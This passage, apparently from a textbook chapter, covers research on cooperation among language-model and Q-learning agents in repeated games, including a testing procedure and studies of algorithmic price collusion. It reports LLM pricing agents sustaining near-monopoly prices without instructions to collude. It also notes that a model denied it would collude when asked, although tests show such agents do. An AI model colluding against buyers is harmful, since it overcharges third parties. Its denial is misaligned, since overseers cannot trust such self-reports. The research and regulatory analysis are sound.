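Trigger strategies need memory, and theory suggests that more memory can only help. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested this with seven open models in four social dilemmas. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

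When the models could see no earlier rounds, they mostly defected. Cooperation usually peaked when they could see five rounds or fewer, then fell as the history grew longer. This happened in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it saw two rounds and 20.6 per cent when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more at every history length.

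The cause was mainly the content of the history. When Liu and colleagues kept the prompt equally long but replaced the real history with invented rounds of cooperation, the models cooperated much more. They suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both stay in the history for many rounds and lead to more defections. This is the problem of mistaken punishment from an earlier section. A model that reacts to any defection in its prompt is close to playing grim trigger, and a longer history makes it less forgiving.

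Reasoning often made the decline worse, but models that kept cooperating wrote more about future benefits. To test whether this kind of reasoning affects cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games, three of which it hadn't trained on. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning.

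Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition worked about equally well with two, three or four rounds of history, but this is weak evidence of how an agent that keeps a full log would behave. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), however, even a minimal memory sharply reduced cooperation among Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around a two-dimensional plane and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. A designer may do better to give agents a short summary, such as whether a punishment is due, than a transcript.

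### Paying to punish

The benchmark has no costly fines, which matter most in groups. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tests them in a public goods game. Each round, agents receive 20 tokens and choose between two institutions, only one of which lets members spend tokens to sanction each other. Agents then decide how much to contribute.

This setup separates three decisions that a single cooperation rate would combine: whether to accept the risk of sanctions, whether to contribute, and whether to pay to punish others. It can therefore reveal second-order free-riding. The study found that reasoning models were often less cooperative than models without explicit reasoning. But reasoning can't fully explain selfish play, because in the benchmark's single-round games Gemini without reasoning defected about as consistently as the reasoning models did.

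### Training a model to resist exploitation

Prompts are easy to change, so a developer may prefer to train reciprocity into the model. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA described earlier, to Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained the model with eight random seeds and measured its average reward over 256 games per seed.

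The trained model earned nearly the full cooperative payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a bargaining game without communication when it played a copy of itself or an agent that always cooperates. In both games, it defected against an agent that always defects. In another game, with communication, it cooperated with cooperative learners and avoided exploitation by selfish ones. Fine-tuning can therefore produce the conditional cooperation that trigger strategies require.

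The model could have earned more by exploiting the agent that always cooperates, so it wasn't giving a selfish best reply to every partner. That is welcome, but it means an owner could improve on the model's payoff against such partners. Piche and colleagues always paired models trained with the same seed, so their results don't show whether models from separate training runs would cooperate. Stastny and colleagues found that separately trained agents can fail to cooperate when they have learned different ideas of a fair outcome.

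### A test procedure

Models differ so much, and wording matters so much, that a designer should test the exact model, prompt and memory that the agent will use. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation also varies between generations of models, so an update is a reason to repeat the test. The following procedure combines the methods above:

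1. State the game completely. Give the payoffs, the agent's goal and δ, use neutral labels, and change the order of the actions between runs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had said that each game ended at a random point between rounds 7 and 15 and that the players knew the upper limit. In fact every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt gave no information about when it would end. Models kept cooperating at rates of 0.89 to 0.95, which would have contradicted theory if they had known the last round, but not when they didn't.
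2. Run two controls, a single round and a repeated game with a known last round. An agent that cooperates in both isn't doing it for the future reward.
3. Ask for the agent's choice in the first round and after each possible outcome, as Pal and colleagues did. With 50 trials per situation, the standard error of each rate is at most 7 percentage points. Repeat this with histories of different lengths.
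4. Vary δ on both sides of the threshold. In the standard example, where the threshold is 1/2, the test should include values such as 0.2 and 0.4 as well as 0.6 and 0.9.
5. Change the payoffs so that the threshold moves. If mutual defection pays 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent that responds to incentives may cooperate at δ = 0.6 in the original game but has reason to stop in the new one. An agent that repeats familiar play will probably do the same in both.
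6. Vary the partner. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses four fixed policies (tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect) as well as a second model. Copies of the agent aren't enough. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, found that models cooperate with a supposed copy because they expect it to act as they do, and that they cooperate just as much with a stranger they expect to act alike.
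7. Vary the wording, including the instructions an owner is likely to add, such as "maximise our profit".
8. Inject a defection. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, replace one of the partner's actions with a defection and then have the partner go back to cooperating. In separate runs, replace one of the agent's own actions, to see whether it makes amends or continues to defect.

The injected defection gives two measures. *Retaliation* is how much more often the agent defects in the next round than in matching games with no injected defection. *Forgiveness* is how soon the agent cooperates again. A third measure, *exploitability*, is how much more a partner can earn from its best reply than from cooperating throughout. If the agent's policy depends only on the last round, exploitability can be computed from the answers in step 3, using the planning method from the section on punishment.

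An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the standard example with δ = 0.8, where a partner that always cooperates with a cooperative agent earns 10, five known policies give:

| Policy | Retaliates? | Rounds of defection before it forgives | Partner's gain from exploiting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | No | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Forgiver | Yes | 1 | 0.56 |
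| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | Never | 0.56 |
| Grim trigger | Yes | Never | 0 |

Tit-for-tat and Forgiver give the same results after one injected defection and differ only in the last column. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting against a partner that has gone back to cooperating, because defecting earns 3 and the strategy repeats any move that worked. It returns to cooperation only after both agents defect. A partner's defection can also hurt the agent much more than it helps the partner. A partner that always defects against Forgiver gains only 0.56 but reduces Forgiver's payoff from 10 to 2.22.

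When the agent's answers are partly random, the evaluator needs enough runs to tell such policies apart. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between two conditions requires about 100 independent runs per condition. Rounds within one game aren't independent, since an early defection can affect all the later rounds.

If an agent's choices depend on more than the last round, the exploitability computed from one-round answers is only an estimate. The evaluator should therefore also train a learner against the agent, or instruct another language model to earn as much as possible from it, and compare that opponent's earnings with the payoff from steady cooperation.

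## When cooperation harms people outside the agreement

Trigger strategies work just as well for an agreement to overcharge a third party as for one that harms nobody else, such as two firms' agreement to keep to their quotas on a shared cluster. Sellers in a market also face a social dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the others but all earn more if none of them does.

### Two sellers and their buyers

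In a *Cournot duopoly*, two sellers each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the profit on each unit, its price minus its cost, is 15 − total output. Each seller's profit is then its own output times (15 − total output).

- If each seller does the best it can against the other, both produce 5 and earn 5 × 5 = 25. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round.
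- If both hold back to 3.75, they maximise their joint profit, and each earns 3.75 × 7.5 = 28.1.
- If one holds back and the other cheats, the cheat does best by producing 5.625. It earns 31.6 and leaves its partner with 21.1.

A seller who cheats therefore gains 3.52 once and loses 3.13 in every later round if both sellers go back to producing 5. By the deterrence condition, grim trigger keeps both sellers restraining their output if δ is at least 3.52/(3.52 + 3.13), or about 0.53. The sellers need to be only slightly more patient than the agents in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

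The sellers' restraint raises the price by 2.5. Buyers pay 2.5 more for each of the 7.5 units they still buy, which costs them 18.75. They also stop buying 2.5 units that were worth more to them than the old price, and so lose another 3.1. In total, the buyers lose 21.9 a round, while the two sellers together gain 6.25.

A designer who applies the utilitarian rule to the sellers alone would choose restraint, which gives them 56.3 instead of 50. If the designer also counts the buyers, the total is 84.4 under restraint and 100 under competition, so the designer would choose competition.

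### Language models as the sellers

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two Gemini Pro agents play this game with the same payoffs. Both started with an output of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5. The first then cut to 3.75, and the second followed. By the fifth round, both were producing exactly the cartel's output.

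Yao and colleagues then took control of one seller and made it produce 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The other seller raised its output to 5. At those outputs the controlled seller earns 24.6, less than the 28.1 it earned from restraint. The timing of the reply is unclear, because the paper records both moves in the same round even though the sellers move simultaneously. When the researchers made the controlled seller cut its output to 2.5 as an apology, the other seller went back to 3.75. The apologising seller then earns 21.9 and its partner 32.8, so the apology is much like the restitution described in the section on punishment.

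The agents restrained their output less near the known final round. One agent produced 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, the best reply to an output of 4.5.

Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour as cooperation, trust and forgiveness, but their "social optimum" counts only the agents' own payoffs. A competition authority might call the same behaviour collusion. Their formula also fits two large buyers who value each unit at 15 and pay a price equal to the total they buy. When both agree to buy less, the price falls and the suppliers lose 21.9 in surplus.

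The agents may not have worked out the strategy for themselves. Yao and colleagues give an example of their cooperative prompt from a companion game about sharing network capacity. In it, they explained that everyone would profit from lower bids, suggested signalling with a low bid, and told the agent to punish exploitation. When a plainer Cournot prompt set only the goal of the highest total profit over all rounds, the agents changed their output slowly, and their behaviour depended on their random first moves. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. The experiment shows that a language model can run a cartel, but it is weaker evidence on whether one would start a cartel without instructions to cooperate.

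Yao and colleagues also estimate how much weight each agent gives to the other's payoff, and find that this weight rises from 0 to 1 as the outputs fall to 3.75. But a selfish agent that fears retaliation would also produce 3.75. Selfishness explains the last rounds better, because an agent that valued its partner's profit as much as its own would have kept producing 3.75 until the end.

### Pricing by trial and error

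Economists found similar behaviour in much simpler programs before language models could play such games. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied *Q-learning* in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the total discounted profit from each action in each situation. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it just took, moving it part of the way towards the profit it earned plus δ times the highest estimate in the new situation. The program starts by choosing at random and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

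In the main experiment, two programs sold similar products and each chose one of 15 prices every round. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each program's table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs had a discount factor of 0.95, had no information about demand and could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and ended a session once neither program's highest-valued action in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

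On a scale from 0 per cent (the competitive profit) to 100 per cent (the monopoly profit), the programs averaged between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the figure was 85 per cent, and many pairs settled at a price of 1.78, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92.

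High prices alone don't prove that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round and let the other respond with the strategy it had learned. After a cut from 1.78, the other program lowered its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, however large the first cut was. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

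After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as a punishment but is hard to explain as a drift back to the resting point. None of the pairs learned grim trigger. Programs that experiment make many accidental price cuts, and grim trigger would have kept their prices low permanently after the first one.

### How learners can discover cooperation

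Naive learners usually end up defecting, for the reasons given in the section on training. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that Q-learners can escape mutual defection under certain conditions. These learners remember one round and train by self-play, with both copies using the same Q-table. They learn win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both agents made the same choice and defects otherwise.

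The proof applies only if this policy is an equilibrium. Under it, agents respond to a defection with one round of mutual defection, which is never enough to deter cheating in the standard example, so the theorem doesn't cover that game. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 2.5 instead of 2, an agent that cheated would gain 0.5 in that round and lose 1.5 in the next, so the policy would be an equilibrium for any δ above 1/3.

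With that payoff and δ = 0.5, the simplest version of the process, without random exploration, could go as follows:

1. After mutual defection, the table gives defecting a value of 3 and cooperating 2.5. After mutual cooperation, it gives defecting 4.5 and cooperating 4. Both copies therefore start by defecting. Permanent mutual defection is worth only 2, so the value of defecting falls from 3 towards 2.
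2. When it drops below 2.5, both copies try cooperating. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 3 in this pattern, so its value falls from 4.5 towards 3.
3. When it drops below 4, both copies keep cooperating. This is worth 5, so the value of cooperating rises and they have no reason to change again.

The process depends on the agents starting with optimistic values for cooperation, meaning values higher than what they currently earn. It also depends on the two copies sharing a table, which makes them switch at the same moment. If they learned separately, an agent that tried cooperating could easily meet a defector. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to programs that occasionally explore at random, and find similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks. Calvano and colleagues' programs had separate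 tables, but they too colluded almost perfectly when they started with high values and didn't explore at random.

### Language models that set prices

A firm might hesitate to use a program that needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, but language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

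Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they told it that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were higher with the first, and profits with that prompt were close to a monopoly's. In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and each seller earned an average of 27.2 a round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly.

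Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up by returning to earlier points in their GPT-4 runs and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each change is only about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup, and the replacement also erased the agent's other notes. Still, the opposite effects show that the content of the notes influenced prices.

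Other work suggests the behaviour isn't limited to one model or one kind of market. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the comparison of prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference, but lower prices. Under the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was below the competitive price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that sold several products divided the markets between themselves.

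### Learned punishment or failure to learn

Economists usually use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Prices can also be high because sellers haven't noticed that a cut would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learners restricted their output even when they had no memory and ignored the future, and so couldn't punish or be deterred. These Q-learners restricted output even more than the others did.

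Calvano and colleagues' own programs, by contrast, earned only slightly more without memory than they would have at the available price closest to the competitive one. With memory, their profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent as δ fell to 0.35. (It rose slightly at still lower values, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of δ on learning.) Together with the forced price cuts, this is good evidence that the programs learned to punish. It does not show that they played fully rationally, since both were playing a best reply in only about half of the sessions, and they almost never reached a subgame perfect equilibrium. But most programs that fell short could have gained very little by changing their strategy.

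The evidence is weaker for language models. After a competitor cut its price by 0.10, Fish and colleagues' agents cut theirs by an average of about 0.01 under the first prompt and 0.002 under the second. This looks like mild retaliation, but it doesn't establish that a price cut would be unprofitable. When an agent with the first prompt competed against one with the second, the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. Agents weighing future punishment against immediate gain should have lowered their prices, although the instruction didn't say how much to discount later profits. As in the benchmark games of the last section, familiar patterns of play may matter more than the strength of the incentive.

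Buyers pay the same high price whether a pricing program is avoiding a price war or missing easy profits. The cause still matters to the firm, which would probably replace a program that was missing easy profits but keep one that was avoiding a price war. The cause also affects which remedies would work, since hiding competitors' prices from a program that ignores them would change nothing.

The Q-learning results survived some changes better than others:

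| Change in Calvano and colleagues' experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, main setting | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| New partner after training, at first | about 20% |

Part of the drop with three sellers came from learning rather than incentives, because a larger table needs more exploration. When the programs explored more, the profit gain was close to 75 per cent. The programs that got new partners recovered most of their profit gain in less than a tenth of the original training time.

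It is harder to establish whether this happens in real markets. In a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes, although profits began to rise much earlier. Firms could train programs in a simulator first, but the result with new partners suggests that much of what they learned would not carry over. The best field evidence is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and others. According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary, it found that pricing software increased profit margins only where several competing stations had adopted it. That is consistent with collusion, but we can't tell from margins how the software reacted to a price cut.

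### What the law reaches

Antitrust policy, as Calvano and colleagues described it in 2020, typically targets explicit agreements between competitors. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without such an agreement, and their owners may not know what they have learned. Fish and colleagues still call this the hardest form of algorithmic collusion to regulate. They quote a 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad said companies must understand their pricing technology, but his speech doesn't make high prices illegal where nobody agreed to them.

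Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities and courts can demand a pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager. A natural test would be to force a price cut and see how the algorithm responds. Asking the program whether it will collude is no substitute for testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not.

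### Breaking up unwanted cooperation

A regulator or marketplace operator can also weaken the incentives that sustain a cartel. In the Cournot example, suppose a seller's output stays hidden for four rounds, or the rules let sellers change it only every four rounds. A seller that cheats then gains for four rounds before any punishment starts. Grim trigger sustains full restraint only if δ⁴ is at least 0.53, so δ has to be at least 0.85. Sellers with δ = 0.8 could no longer hold their output at 3.75.

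The sellers could still restrict output to about 4.05 each, which keeps the price 6.9 above cost, compared with 7.5 under full restraint and 5 under competition. A smaller restriction leaves less to gain by cheating, so impatient sellers can sustain a milder cartel. The cluster firms in the standard example have no partial option, because their agents either keep to the quota or overbook. If overbooking stayed hidden for four weeks, grim trigger would need δ⁴ of at least 1/2, so at δ = 0.8 cooperation would collapse completely. Hiding information can therefore harm the desirable agreement more than the cartel.

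Adding sellers may not stop collusion if the sellers are patient. Grim trigger needs a discount factor δ of at least 0.57 with three sellers, 0.61 with four and 0.75 with ten. An entrant that refuses to collude is more disruptive. When Garra added a third participant that priced at random, prices under both prompts fell below the competitive benchmark for that market. But an agent that ignores every agreement would also ruin a shared quota or a public goods game.

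Changing the agents' objectives has the same drawback. Yao and colleagues' agents stopped restraining themselves when told to consider only the current round, but an agent with that objective would also overbook the cluster. A narrower instruction may not be enough, since Garra found that a warning in the prompt reduced pricing above the competitive level but didn't eliminate it.

Damages can be more selective because they depend on the harm to outsiders. Garra cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine has no effect on a cartel's long-run price, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. In Garra's experiment, charging the agents expected damages brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level, and prices no longer differed significantly between the prompts. These results are preliminary and come from one language model, which was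 less prone to collude than GPT-4.

The Cournot example shows how large damages must be to make restraint unprofitable. Under full restraint, each seller overcharges by 2.5 on 3.75 units, or 9.4, and earns 3.1 more than under competition. Expected damages of a third of the overcharge would cancel that gain, but the sellers could switch to a milder restraint, producing 4.375 each, and still gain 0.5. To make every degree of restraint unprofitable, expected damages must be at least half the overcharge, as when sellers have to repay three times the overcharge and courts catch them one time in six.

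Two firms that keep to a cluster quota overcharge nobody, so they would owe nothing under this rule and could keep cooperating. But a court has to know the competitive price to calculate an overcharge. That price comes from a formula in the example, but in a real market the court would have to estimate it, perhaps from a period or region in which the sellers did not use pricing programs.
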